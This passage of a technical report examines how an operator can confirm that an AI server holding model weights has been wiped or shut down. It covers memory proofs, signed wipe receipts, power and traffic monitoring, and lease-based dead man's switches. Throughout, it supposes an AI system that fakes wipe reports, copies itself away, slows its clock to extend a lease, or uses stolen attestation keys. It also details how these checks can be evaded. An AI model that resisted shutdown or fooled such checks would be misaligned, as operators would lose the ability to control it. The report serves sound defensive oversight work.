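The full graph of Bursuc and colleagues is feasible. At this size it needs about 2,400 hashes for each 32-byte block. If each of the eight accelerators computed a billion hashes a second, filling their memory would take about 100 minutes, roughly twelve times as long as sending the data. The light graph would cut the work by a factor of about 50, but it isn't secure here. The accelerators could compute 400 million hashes in a 50-millisecond round, so the light graph's 16-point paths would hardly delay them. The full graph would remain secure because its paths are billions of points long.

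Timing is a bigger obstacle than computing power. The operator is in another country, and light in a fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. From 1,000 km away, the round trip takes at least 10 milliseconds, and a helper in the next rack could reply just as quickly as the server. Distance bounding therefore needs a trusted timing device beside the server, closer to it than any helper could be. An operator who has such a device there, with its own connection, is much better off than the operator in the example.

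### Testing accelerator memory by its speed

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test on an H100, the type of accelerator in the example server. The test checks whether a large block of random data is occupying the accelerator's memory. The researchers designed it to monitor how people use powerful chips when neither the chip nor the machine around it can be trusted, not to confirm erasure.

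The verifier first has the accelerator store a 60 GB block of random data. At an unpredictable moment, the verifier sends fresh nonces, which the accelerator must combine with the block using Argon2id, a hash function that uses a lot of memory. Each step determines which data the next step reads, so the accelerator can't fetch the data in advance. The reads are fast if the block is in the accelerator's own memory, but slower if it is in the server's ordinary memory, because the data then has to cross a slower connection.

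In 550 measurements, the difference between the two cases was more than 350 milliseconds. The gap remained clear when Monfared and colleagues ran the test remotely, so this test is more practical over long distances than one that depends on microseconds. They also ran language models on the same accelerator. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, needed so much memory that part of the block had to be stored in ordinary memory, and the reply was visibly slower.

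The test used little power and hardly slowed the models, but it filled most of the accelerator's memory. Filling the memory is a drawback for monitoring, but it is what the operator wants when confirming an erasure.

If all eight accelerators in the example passed at once, they would have 160 GB left between them. The 500 GB weights file wouldn't fit, but a compressed copy would. People often compress models to four bits per parameter, and at that size the example's 250 billion parameters take up 125 GB. A test for erasure would need a bigger block and would have to cover the drives separately.

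Monfared and colleagues call their measurements statistical indicators and offer no cryptographic proof. They did not set a formal threshold for passing or measure how often the test would give a wrong verdict. To stop a different type of chip from answering in place of the one being tested, they propose mixing in the tiny rounding errors characteristic of each accelerator model. A second H100 makes the same errors as the first, so it could still answer in its place. They accept this for monitoring, but it is a serious gap when confirming an erasure, because data centres that have one H100 usually have many.

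### What a correct answer leaves open

A successful proof is far better evidence than a "wipe complete" message. In the earlier example, where the operator saw a 5% chance of a faked report, the message left about a one in 19 chance that it was false. If the server also passes a test that a cheating server would pass at most once in 1,000 attempts, that chance falls to about one in 18,000. It would still be only about one in 3,800 if the operator had started with a 20% chance of deception, so the operator no longer depends much on guessing the AI system's intentions.

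These figures cover only the memory that the verifier filled, and a server has storage that no ordinary program can fill. Stale copies of the weights could survive in the surplus flash on the example's data drives. The server's management computer also has its own storage, which is large enough to hold credentials. An unlisted drive would invalidate the proof, because the counting argument depends on knowing the memory size.

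Bursuc et al. and Gil-Pons et al. both distinguish their protocols from permanent data destruction. The protocols aim to leave malware no space to run, which doesn't require making the old data unrecoverable by a forensic laboratory. An operator worried about someone seizing the drives would still need a sanitize command.

The proof also covers only one machine at one moment. If a copy exists elsewhere, the server could download it again in 400 seconds once the random data is gone. Husain and colleagues' scheme therefore installs legitimate software immediately after the proof, while there is still no room for anything else.

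The most important limitation for a remote erasure order is that the server must send the proof back to the operator. In the example, the link failed long before enough random data could have reached the server. A seed could have arrived in time, and the server could have used it to fill every drive, but it could not have sent its answers back over the dead link. The operator learns no more from a missing proof than from a missing acknowledgement.

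An unanswered challenge does not show that the AI system survived, either. An ordinary wipe may leave no program to answer, and a server that filled its accelerators with random data loses that data when the power fails. If the link comes back the next day and the data is still there, the verifier can send its challenge then. Correct answers would still show that the server's memory is full of random data, but the AI system would have had a day to copy itself elsewhere first.

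## Signed evidence from hardware that survives the wipe

A wipe can leave one small part of the server intact to report the result. The operator can rely on that report only if the AI system could not have written it, so the reporting part needs its own processor, its own signing key and firmware that the AI system can't change. Chip makers already build similar hardware for remote attestation, in which protected hardware signs a statement about the software or state of its host machine.

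### How remote attestation works

People usually use attestation to decide whether to trust a machine with something valuable. For example, a company might send a server the decryption key for its model only after the server proves that it is running approved software.

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is a document from the body that develops internet standards, and it defines the roles in this exchange. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier checks the evidence, and the relying party acts on the verifier's conclusion. In a remote wipe, the server is the attester, and the operator can be both verifier and relying party. A regulator who accepts an independent laboratory's conclusion is only a relying party.

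The part of the attester that collects and signs the evidence must be isolated from the part the evidence describes. Otherwise, an AI system could forge the evidence about its own server.

NVIDIA's H100 accelerator shows how this works in practice. Gu and colleagues traced most of the following steps.

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the chip. Only a security processor inside the accelerator can read it. NVIDIA also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine accelerator.
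2. At start-up, permanent code in the chip checks the first piece of firmware before running it. The chip then combines its secret with hashes of certain firmware, called measurements, to produce the key that will sign its reports. If somebody changes that firmware, the chip produces a different signing key.
3. The verifier sends a nonce.
4. The accelerator returns a signed report with the nonce and 64 records, each containing the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
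5. The verifier checks the signature and a chain of five certificates that ends with NVIDIA's own. It uses its own copy of that last certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the others.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with a list of allowed values from NVIDIA. If one doesn't match, the accelerator isn't in the expected state.

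This is good evidence about the accelerator's firmware but not about erasure, because an accelerator with part of the weights in its memory would produce the same measurements as a blank one running the same firmware. Confirming a wipe requires the protected hardware to carry out the erasure, or at least observe it, and then sign the result.

### A wipe receipt for the example server

Suppose the example server has a more secure management computer (BMC), with a signing key and a counter that nobody can turn back. The BMC also controls the key that encrypts all ten drives. When it receives an erasure order, it does the following.

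1. It checks the operator's signature on the order and saves a note of the order in its own memory.
2. It stops the main processors and cuts the power to system memory.
3. It destroys the storage key.
4. It resets the accelerators, which clear their memory as they restart.
5. It advances the counter by one.
6. It signs a receipt containing the order's nonce and the result.
7. It stores the receipt and tries to send it.

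The note in step 1 is there in case someone cuts the power partway through the wipe. When the power returns, the processor reads the note and finishes the wipe before signing anything.

Each field in the receipt blocks a particular false claim.

| Field | False claim it blocks |
|---|---|
| Identity of the management processor | That a receipt from a wiped spare server belongs to this one |
| Hash of the processor's firmware | That the approved firmware did the erasing, when altered firmware signed without erasing anything |
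| The order's nonce | That a receipt from last month's drill answers today's order |
| Serial numbers of the drives and accelerators | That the wipe covered the whole server, when the processor controlled only part of it |
| Result for each drive and accelerator | That the wipe was complete, when one drive failed |
| Counter value | That the storage key is gone for good, when somebody can restore a saved copy |

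The counter works because the processor stores the storage key only in encrypted form. To decrypt it, the processor computes

w = F(s, c)

where s is a secret fixed in the chip, c is the counter's current value, and F is a function whose output looks random to anyone without s. Suppose somebody saves the encrypted storage key before the wipe and puts it back afterwards. The counter has moved on to c + 1, so the processor computes a different w and can't decrypt the old copy. But anyone who extracts s from the chip can compute the old w and undo the wipe.

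A counter must also keep its value when the power is off. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests burning a tiny fuse in the chip each time the counter advances, because a burned fuse is hard to restore. This is practical only for counters that advance rarely, as a wipe counter does.

The management processor should give the storage key directly to the drives' encryption hardware, because the key must never pass through the main processors, where an AI system with administrator rights could copy it. Sending a 32-byte key over the example's link would take about 26 nanoseconds, compared with 400 seconds for the weights file. A thief would still need the drives' encrypted contents, but those remain in place after a wipe that only destroys the key.

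### A receipt that arrives late

A receipt is perhaps a kilobyte, so the processor could send it before the example's link failed if it finished in time. Otherwise, the processor keeps the receipt in its own storage until the link returns. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which a device saves its start-up measurements until it can reach the verifier and get a nonce. In their arrangement, the device must ensure that old values are still correct when it signs them.

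If the receipt arrives the next day, its nonce ties it to this order but doesn't show whether the wipe happened one second or twenty hours after the order. In twenty hours, somebody at the site could have copied the weights onto a portable drive.

A signed timestamp would help, but many protected environments have no internal clock and can't rely on an outside one. O'Gara and colleagues add that an attacker might speed up or slow down a clock by changing its temperature or power supply. It would be simpler for the processor to count the seconds between the order's arrival and the erasure and include that number in the receipt. An attacker could interfere with this count in the same way, and it can't include any time before the order arrived, but it doesn't require the date.

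The operator should also send a new nonce when the link returns and ask what the counter's current value is and whether the server has a new storage key. The old receipt shows that the wipe happened, while the new answer shows whether somebody has since put the server back into use. According to Birkholz and colleagues, even a fresh answer can go out of date right after the device signs it.

The receipt can't confirm anything to the operator until it arrives, but because it is signed, the operator doesn't need to trust whoever delivers it. For example, the management processor could display the receipt as a barcode on its screen, and somebody at the site could photograph it and send it from a phone. That person could withhold the receipt but couldn't change it without invalidating the signature.

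### Which parts exist

Many of the necessary components are already in use. The H100 can sign reports about itself, and Gu and colleagues describe a separate security chip, present in some systems, that checks the accelerator's earliest firmware. O'Gara and colleagues list protected signing modules, one-way counters and secure memory among the components that could help enforce rules on AI. Their work, from an August 2024 workshop, is about proving how people use AI chips, with applications such as licences built into the chips. Nobody appears to have combined these components into a wipe receipt for an AI server.

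An ordinary baseboard management controller (BMC) is a poor choice for signing the receipt, because NVIDIA's security model for the H100 includes the BMC among the routes an attacker may use to interfere with the accelerator. To be suitable, the BMC would need its own hardware key and its own checks at start-up.

It would also need direct control over the storage. An ordinary BMC could only command the self-encrypting data drives to destroy their own keys and then sign whatever they reported, and the system drives may have no such keys. O'Gara and colleagues make the general point that a secure module's output can't be trusted if somebody has corrupted its input.

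The accelerators have the same weakness. A reset can make an H100 delete its session keys and wipe its memory before the rest of the server can access it. But if the management processor relied on the scrubbing procedure's completion signal, which can be forged, it could sign a false result without detecting the forgery.

Each accelerator could instead sign its own result. Birkholz and colleagues describe a large network router in which each module produces its own evidence, and a main module collects it and sends it to the verifier. In the example server, the management processor would collect eight results from the accelerators and ten from the drives. The accelerators already have signing keys, so NVIDIA would mainly need to add a record of the last memory wipe to the signed report. That record would need the order's nonce or a protected counter; otherwise it could describe an older wipe.

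The H100's existing counters can't reliably confirm a wipe. According to Monfared and colleagues, someone with privileged access to the server can reset, forge or suppress them, and the accelerator has no sealed log.

### Attacks on attestation hardware

A receipt is only as reliable as the protection of its signing key. Many attestation systems keep their keys in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor designed to stop even the machine's administrator from reading or changing its contents. The H100's confidential-computing mode relies on both a TEE in the server's main processor and the accelerator's own protections.

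In October 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that these keys are much easier to steal than many users had assumed. Chuang, Seto and colleagues attached a device to the connection between a server's processor and its memory and observed the traffic. They built the equipment for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine with all its security updates, and could then sign false reports for machines with no protection.

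The post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time needed at about 15 minutes. It adds that one forged report received Intel's highest trust rating despite containing nonsensical measurements. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers also took keys from AMD's equivalent technology, including a version with newer defences.

Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, without extracting NVIDIA's key, and then ran AI work with no TEE protection. A wipe receipt could fail in the same way if its attestation came from a blank accelerator elsewhere while the one being checked still held the weights. The operator should therefore keep a list of every accelerator's serial number and public key from the day of installation, and the receipt should tie those accelerators to this particular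 server.

Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) mentions two earlier attacks, Wiretap and Battering RAM, on servers with an older type of memory. The forum post *Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications* quotes the Wiretap researchers' warning that a stolen key lets any hacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware". SGX is one of Intel's TEEs.

All three attacks require physical access to the server. Intel and AMD say their TEEs aren't meant to prevent such attacks, and SC Media reports that neither company plans to issue mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a microcode update, which changes a processor's internal instructions, can't fix the memory encryption in existing chips. Monfared and colleagues note that NVIDIA also excludes advanced physical attacks.

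The companies' position is reasonable for a cloud provider that guards its own building. It is less reassuring for a wipe receipt, because the operator may suspect the people who run the building. An AI system can't attach a device to the memory on its own, but someone at the site might help it.

Given the earlier 5% chance of a blocked wipe and a faked report, an unsigned message left about a one in 19 chance that the system had not been erased. If a system that blocks the wipe has a 1% chance of also producing a valid signature, a signed receipt reduces that to about one in 1,800. If someone at the site has already stolen the key and is helping the system, the receipt is no stronger evidence than the unsigned message.

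Software attacks are more worrying if the AI system is acting alone, because some don't require anyone at the site. Gu and colleagues cite a series of flaws in AMD's and Intel's TEEs, published between 2022 and 2026, that require firmware and microcode updates. The verifier can use the firmware hash in the receipt to reject versions with known flaws, but this doesn't help after somebody has stolen the signing key, because the thief can put the correct hash in a forged receipt.

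### Protecting the signing key

A separate management processor would avoid the attack on memory traffic if it kept its key and working memory inside one chip. O'Gara and colleagues also argue that small, separate security modules tend to have fewer hidden flaws than a complex processor. They want the strongest designs to generate the key inside the chip, so the factory never has a copy.

An attacker with enough time could still open the chip. O'Gara and colleagues discuss enclosures that detect tampering and delete the keys inside, as some commercial security modules already do. An enclosure for a whole AI server also has to let out a lot of heat, and false alarms could interrupt work across thousands of chips. If the enclosure also protected the storage key, a false alarm would erase the server's drives.

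Another approach is to check where the hardware is. Chuang and colleagues report that several projects now accept only machines in secure cloud facilities, or specific processors known to be in safe places. *Mind the Gap* describes a protocol that combines evidence from the chip maker with evidence from the data centre's operator. It also mentions Intel's planned Platform Ownership Endorsement, which addresses physical attacks. These methods make it harder to pass off a machine in a private garage as one in a guarded data centre. They are less useful if the data centre's operator is the suspect, since that operator supplies half of the evidence.

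### What a valid receipt proves

Suppose the link in the example comes back and the operator gets a valid receipt listing all ten drives and eight accelerators. The serial numbers match the operator's records, the firmware has no known flaws, and the counter has advanced by one. If the signing key is still secret, the AI system can't have forged the receipt.

The signed receipt proves only that the management processor carried out the wipe order on the storage it controls. It wouldn't tell the operator about an extra drive that someone plugged in last week, because the processor never controlled that drive. It also wouldn't cover a copy of the weights that was taken off the system the day before the wipe.

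## Checking from outside: power, network traffic and inspection

If the link to the server is dead, a receipt can't reach the operator, but someone at the data centre can still read the power meter on the server's rack. An AI system inside the server can't change that reading unless it has also broken into the meter or the network that carries the meter's data. Staff can also check what the server is sending, inspect the server itself, or take out its drives.

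### Power and heat

*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements of a server very similar to the one in the example, with the same eight accelerators. The manufacturer rates the server at 10.2 kW, but it never drew more than 8.48 kW.

| State of the server | Power draw |
|---|---|
| Stress test of the accelerators and main processors | 8.43 kW |
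| Training a language model | 7.92 kW |
| Training an image classifier in small batches | 4.68 kW |
| Idle | 1.86 kW |
| Switched off but plugged in | Perhaps 0.1 kW |
| Unplugged | 0 |

The figure for a switched-off server is a rough guess based on smaller machines. *Towards Eco-friendly Database Management Systems* (2009) reports 9.24 W for a motherboard and power supply with the system off. In the forum post *Poweredge T300 power drain when turned off* (2018), the owner of a small Dell server reported 14 W for each power supply. At that rate, the example server's six supplies would draw 84 W.

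Suppose the meter read 7.9 kW when the operator sent the order and 1.9 kW a few minutes later. The heavy computation has stopped, but the 500 GB weights file may still be on the drives, because flash memory keeps its contents without power.

Measuring an accelerator's power draw doesn't show whether its memory still holds weights. In *The Model Parking Tax*, Vadari (2026) filled an idle H100's memory in steps up to 64 GB, and its power draw changed by less than 1 W. Loading a real language model instead of blank data made a difference of 0.03 W. Power draw barely changes because memory chips regularly refresh all their cells, whether or not the cells hold useful data.

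The meter can detect whether a program has an open session with the accelerator. Opening one raised the H100's idle power from 71.8 W to 121.7 W, because the chip's clock jumps to full speed and stays there. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) found raised idle power on six types of accelerator, and *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) gives 72.5 W for an idle H100, close to Vadari's 71.8 W. On the example server, closing all eight sessions would lower the reading by about 400 W. The AI system would then no longer be ready to run, though someone could reload it from the drives.

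A power reading can still improve the operator's estimate of whether the wipe worked. In the earlier calculation, the chance of erasure after silence was 0.875, and most of the doubt came from the possibility that the order never arrived. If the order also includes an instruction to switch the server off after the wipe, and the power reading then drops to the level of a switched-off server, the order almost certainly arrived. The chance of erasure rises to 0.855 / (0.855 + 0.0225), or about 0.974. The remaining doubt is that the wipe failed and the server switched off anyway. A power failure at the site could also explain both the dead link and the low reading, but the meters on neighbouring racks would show it.

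A low reading can also be misleading in several ways.

- The load may be on another cord. NVIDIA's server balances its load across six power supplies. A meter on only one of them would show 1.3 kW during heavy training, less than the idle figure for the whole server.
- The AI system may be working in short bursts. If the meter takes one reading a minute, it can miss thirty seconds of computation. A meter that adds up the total energy used would catch it.
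- The AI system may be running on less hardware. A compressed 125 GB copy fits on two accelerators, and keeping a session open on both adds only about 100 W between bursts of work.
- Somebody may turn the server back on. NVIDIA warns that the power button doesn't cut all power, and that standby power remains until somebody unplugs the cords. On Lenovo's servers, the management computer can respond to a remote request to power on in this state, according to Lenovo's *Turn off the server*.

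The operator needs earlier readings from the same server to notice an extra 100 W. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that predicts a server's power draw from its workload, with an average error of 11.4%. At 7.9 kW, that error is about 900 W, too large to reveal an extra 100 W. The paper also reports that language models and image classifiers have different power patterns, so a detailed record might suggest what kind of model had been running.

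Almost all the electricity ends up as heat, so sensors in the exhaust air or cooling water provide a rough check on the power meter. They respond more slowly than the meter, and neighbouring servers can affect their readings. Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021) suggests monitoring the electromagnetic radiation a machine gives off as it runs code, which could reveal that somebody had changed the software after an inspection. Neither method can detect a file that no program is using.

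### Network traffic

A network tap copies or records the traffic on a cable. If the link in the example broke outside the building, a tap beside the server could show whether the server was still sending data. Even an idle server usually sends some routine messages, so traffic would show that it was still on. A lack of traffic would be as ambiguous as any other lack of response.

The tap's older records may be more useful. If they show that the server sent only 50 GB in total after the weights arrived, neither the 500 GB file nor the compressed 125 GB copy left through that cable. This check works even if the traffic was encrypted, because ordinary encryption hides the contents but not the amount.

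On a busy server, the amount of outgoing traffic is less informative. Sending 500 GB over a week takes about 6.6 Mbit/s, less than a thousandth of the link's capacity, and an AI system could hide that among its normal answers. The tap also misses anything that leaves through a wireless card or on a portable drive. The tap's records must be stored where the AI system can't reach them, or the system could edit them.

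### A phone call and a visit

Calling the data centre is often the quickest check. Somebody there can find the server, read out its serial number and unplug all six power cords while the operator waits. The call won't go through if the phone line uses the same broken cable as the server.

The person on the phone needs to know what the power light and fan noise indicate. On Lenovo's servers, the power light flashes once a second in standby and goes out only when every power cable is disconnected. With one type of network card, the fans keep turning slowly while the server is off, so fan noise doesn't show that the server is running.

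The employee may go to the wrong rack or be helping the AI system. The operator should call a number already on file, because an AI system could imitate an employee's voice on an incoming call. The operator can also choose a word during the call and ask for a photograph of it, handwritten, beside the serial number. This rules out an old picture, but image generators can now fake a new one.

An inspector sent by the operator can find things that the server's own reports would miss, such as an extra drive. The inspector should connect the drives to a separate computer, because the server's software could hide files. Even then, an ordinary read misses old copies of data in the drives' spare flash memory, which only a laboratory can examine.

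The data centre may refuse access to protect other customers' secrets. Mittelsteadt suggests a compromise for military systems such as drones, in which inspectors examine only the parts that matter and assume by default that AI controls the rest. The equivalent for a wipe would be to treat any drive the inspector can't examine as still holding the weights. This rule is sensible, but it means an inspection of nine drives out of ten can't confirm the erasure.

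### Identifying the right machine

Even a thorough inspection is useless if somebody has swapped the server. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying accelerators by small manufacturing differences instead of stored keys, which an attacker with physical access might extract.

One fingerprinting program makes the accelerator's processing units race to read and increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach the counter varies from chip to chip, and the program records that order as a fingerprint. The verifier sends a seed that determines which threads take part and how long each waits, so a fingerprint from an old seed doesn't work for a new one. Somebody must record each chip's fingerprints for a set of seeds beforehand.

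Tee and Happel tested 24 H200 accelerators, a newer relative of the H100, with two seeds and ten runs per seed. A single run took about 2.9 seconds and identified the correct chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%. If errors are independent, one run on each of the example's eight accelerators would identify all eight correctly about 91% of the time.

The test always chose the closest match among the registered chips, so it did not measure how often an unregistered chip would pass as a registered one, which an inspector also needs to know. Tee and Happel say that further work must establish whether fingerprints stay the same after transport, a power cycle or a change in temperature. The effect of a power cycle matters because a wiped server will probably have lost power at least once before the inspector arrives.

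The method was designed to verify a chip's location from a distance by timing its reply. An attacker who made the program run just 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to move the accelerator another 2,900 km away without detection. An inspector standing beside the server doesn't have this problem. But the fingerprint identifies only the accelerators, so somebody could leave them in place and move the drives that hold the weights.

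### Removing and destroying the drives

Shredding the drives is the most reliable way to erase the copies on them because it doesn't depend on the drives' firmware. NVIDIA tells staff to unplug every power cord before opening the server, and unplugging the cords also clears the accelerators and system memory.

The main risk is shredding the wrong drives or missing one of the ten. Somebody should compare the serial numbers with the purchase records, then keep the drives in sight until a witness has watched the shredding. Neither a certificate nor a photograph of metal fragments shows which drives were shredded.

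Shredding also destroys logs that might show what the AI system did. If investigators need the logs, or a law requires the operator to preserve the weights, a trusted third party can lock up the drives instead. The server then can't load the weights from them, but nothing on them has been erased.

### Checking whole data centres

States that agree to limit AI would need similar evidence about thousands of servers. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely separate ways, or layers, to get it. The paper covers activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

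One of their example rules is a halt to developing or widely deploying a model that poses unmanageable risks, but none requires deletion. The last column of the table is an inference from their analysis.

| Layer | Access it needs | Readiness | Claim it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips that securely log their own activity | Some features are common, but severe security problems remain | A stop, and perhaps deletion |
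| Network taps | Devices on the connections between chips, and a trusted cluster to analyse the data | Needs more research, and the strongest versions need new hardware | A stop, and perhaps deletion |
| Power meters and other analogue sensors | Sensors in the data centre, and usually a trusted cluster | Needs more research | A large-scale stop |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who can report safely | Could begin soon | Either, if an insider knows and speaks up |
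| Interviews | Staff who must answer questions | Could begin soon | Either, if liars give themselves away |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals or hacked systems | Exists already, but other parties can't easily check it | Either, with uncertain reliability |

Chip features and network taps might help confirm deletion, because Baker and colleagues think they might show that a model has stayed contained. For example, if known, secure chips held the only keys to the encrypted weights, the weights could be cryptographically erased by destroying the keys. Nobody can rely on these methods yet, because Baker and colleagues expect that people could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress.

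Power meters are much better at detecting a large stop than a small one. If a cluster of 10,000 accelerators in 1,250 servers like the example's went idle, its power draw would fall from about 9.9 MW to 2.3 MW, which would be obvious from the data centre's main meter. If only one server went idle, the total would fall by 0.06%. For this reason, Baker and colleagues consider sensors unlikely to be reliable for small deployments. They have similar doubts about whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work, because a small deployment takes few people to run, so few could reveal it.

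### When nobody can find or reach the system

All these checks require knowing where the machine is. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice about a catastrophically dangerous AI system that had spread worldwide. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre.

One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, creating electromagnetic pulses that might damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses would take about 150 detonations, and buildings would shield many of the computers inside them. The pulses could cripple power grids, and other countries might respond with their own nuclear weapons. He considers this option highly unattractive except in the most extreme circumstances.

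Another option is to shut down the internet. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that this is the only way to guarantee a kill switch works, because the small program that directs an AI agent can run anywhere. Vermeer doubts that even this would be enough. He thinks it is impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to help. Disrupting the systems that route traffic and look up website names might be more feasible, but it would require control of many organisations, and a capable AI system might find a way around it. The shutdown would also disrupt banking, public safety and other essential services. At best, it would contain the AI system, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

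Vermeer thinks specialised AI programs are relatively more likely to work. They would spread between computers and either use up the computing power that the rogue system needs or delete the system. But these programs don't exist yet, and people might lose control of them too. A program restricted enough to stay under control might be too weak to stop the rogue system.

Vermeer doesn't propose a way to confirm that any of these measures has worked. An electromagnetic pulse could destroy the equipment people would use to check, and an internet shutdown would cut off most reports from affected computers. A program that deletes the rogue system could report each computer it had cleaned, but not those it never reached. Authorities would probably have to restore normal service and watch for signs of the system. Even if none appeared, a copy could remain on an unplugged drive.

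## Designs that shut down when contact is lost

Every check described so far needs either a message from the server or a person who can get near it. An operator who plans ahead can do without both by giving the server temporary permission to run, so that it stops by itself unless the operator keeps renewing that permission. Losing contact then shuts the server down, and the operator can work out when it has stopped from the time since the last renewal.

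In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) argues that AI chips need a design that shuts them down when contact is lost, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to shielded chips in unknown places with no internet connection. Engineers call this design a dead man's switch, after the train control that applies the brakes when the driver lets go.

### Leases

In computer science, a lease is a permission that expires after a set time. Gray and Cheriton (1989) introduced the idea for file servers in *Leases*. (This is Cary Gray, not the Jim Gray who named the Two Generals problem.) The server grants a workstation a lease of, say, 10 seconds on its copy of a file, and during that time the server won't change the file without the workstation's approval. If the server can't reach the workstation, it waits until the lease has expired and then makes the change. This works whether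 the workstation crashed or somebody unplugged a cable, because the workstation must stop relying on its copy when the lease expires.

A lease for the example server could work as follows.

1. The server notes the time on its own clock and sends the operator a request with a fresh nonce.
2. If the operator wants the server to carry on, the operator signs a grant that contains the nonce and a length of L seconds.
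3. The server checks the grant. It may now run until L seconds after the time it noted in step 1.
4. It sends its next request well before the lease ends.
5. If the lease runs out, the server stops the AI system.

To shut the system down, the operator stops signing. Sending an ordinary stop order is still worthwhile because, if the order arrives, it saves waiting.

### How long the operator has to wait

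Suppose the server's clock runs slow by a fraction r. While T seconds really pass, the clock counts only (1 − r)T. The lease ends when the clock has counted L seconds:

(1 − r)T = L, so T = L / (1 − r)

Stopping the system takes up to w seconds more. After issuing the last grant, the operator therefore has to wait

L / (1 − r) + w

With a ten-minute lease (L = 600 s), a clock that runs slow by one part in 10,000 (r = 0.0001) and 30 seconds to stop, the wait is 600.06 + 30, or about 630 seconds. Ordinary clock error hardly matters, since even a clock that lost 1% would add only about six seconds.

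The formula holds only if the server starts its countdown no later than when the operator issues the grant. Step 1 ensures this because the server starts counting before it sends its request. If it started counting when the grant arrived, a grant delayed for a day in a queue would start a new ten-minute lease a day late.

Gray and Cheriton deal with the delay differently, by shortening the holder's lease:

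t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2·m_proc) − ε)

Here t_s is the length of the lease as the file server counts it, and t_c is the time that remains for the holder. The message takes m_prop to travel and m_proc to process at each end, and ε allows for disagreement between the clocks. This calculation is fine on an office network, where delays are predictable. It is much less safe on a link where somebody may be deliberately holding messages back, so counting from the request is the better choice here.

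If the operator's own clock runs fast, the operator will stop waiting too early. Gray and Cheriton write that a fast clock at the issuer and a slow clock at the holder are the two dangerous errors, while the opposite errors only cause extra traffic. The two clocks can show different times of day, but there must be a known limit on how fast they drift.

The 630 seconds start from the last grant issued by anyone, which may not be the last one the operator remembers. If two machines sign renewals, both have to stop signing, and the operator needs a reliable record of the last signature. In Gray and Cheriton's design, a file server that loses its lease records in a crash waits for the longest term it ever grants before changing anything. An operator who has lost the records can do the same.

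### Ways to stretch a lease

The nonce stops anyone from replaying an old grant, provided the server accepts a grant only for its latest request and only once. A late grant does little harm, for the same reason that the formula works. A grant that takes nine minutes to arrive gives the server at most one more minute.

A restored backup is harder to deal with. If the AI system runs in a virtual machine and somebody saves its entire state with nine minutes left on the lease, restoring that state a month later could bring back the nonce, the grant and the old clock reading. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses a similar problem, in which agents return to an earlier version of themselves and try to reuse permissions that have since been revoked. It proposes a ledger outside the agent's reach that treats every restored version as new and gives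 it none of its old authority. A lease's countdown and nonce must likewise be kept where a restored backup can't overwrite them.

The clock is the weakest point. An AI system with administrator rights could slow it down or keep setting it back. As r approaches 1, L / (1 − r) grows without limit, and if the clock stops, the lease never ends. Gray and Cheriton's guarantee holds despite crashes and lost messages, but it doesn't cover Byzantine failures, in which a machine misbehaves in arbitrary ways. They count clock failure as Byzantine, and a system that resists shutdown also fits the definition.

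The countdown should therefore run on separate hardware. Many servers have a watchdog timer, a circuit that resets the machine unless a program regularly restarts the timer's countdown. An ordinary watchdog detects only that a program has hung. Any program with sufficient rights can restart the countdown, including an AI system that has taken over the server.

For a lease, the watchdog has to control power to the AI system, create the nonce, check the operator's signature itself and restart its countdown only for a valid grant. The AI system may still carry messages between the watchdog and the operator, because it can only interfere by failing to deliver them, which ends its own lease sooner. Somebody at the site could still bypass the power switch with a cable or tamper with the watchdog's clock.

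### Fencing in server clusters

Companies that run databases have used a similar method for years. Suppose two servers share a disk and the first stops responding. If the second takes over while the first is still writing, they will corrupt the data. The second server therefore has to make sure the first has stopped before it takes over. Engineers call this fencing, or STONITH, for "shoot the other node in the head".

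The most direct way to make sure a silent server is off is to have its management computer (the BMC) cut the power and confirm that it has done so. But the BMC usually draws its power from the same supplies as the server. If those supplies fail, the server is certainly off, but the BMC can't respond, so the surviving server can't confirm the shutdown.

SBD, a fencing program for Linux clusters, needs no confirmation. In its basic form it works like this.

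1. The shared disk has a small slot for each server. Every server keeps reading its own slot, about once a second, and restarts its hardware watchdog only while it can read the disk.
2. To fence a server, the survivor writes a "poison pill" into that server's slot.
3. A server that reads the pill resets itself or switches itself off.
4. A server that can't reach the disk stops restarting its watchdog, and the watchdog resets it.
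5. The survivor waits for a fixed time and then takes over, without a reply.

If the watchdog resets a server whose timer hasn't been restarted for T seconds, the usual rule is that the survivor waits at least 2T. Common settings are 5 seconds for the watchdog and 10 for the wait. The first 5 seconds cover a server that loses access to the disk just as the survivor writes the pill, and the other 5 allow for slow reads and the reset. This is the lease formula again, with T as the lease length and a second T in place of w.

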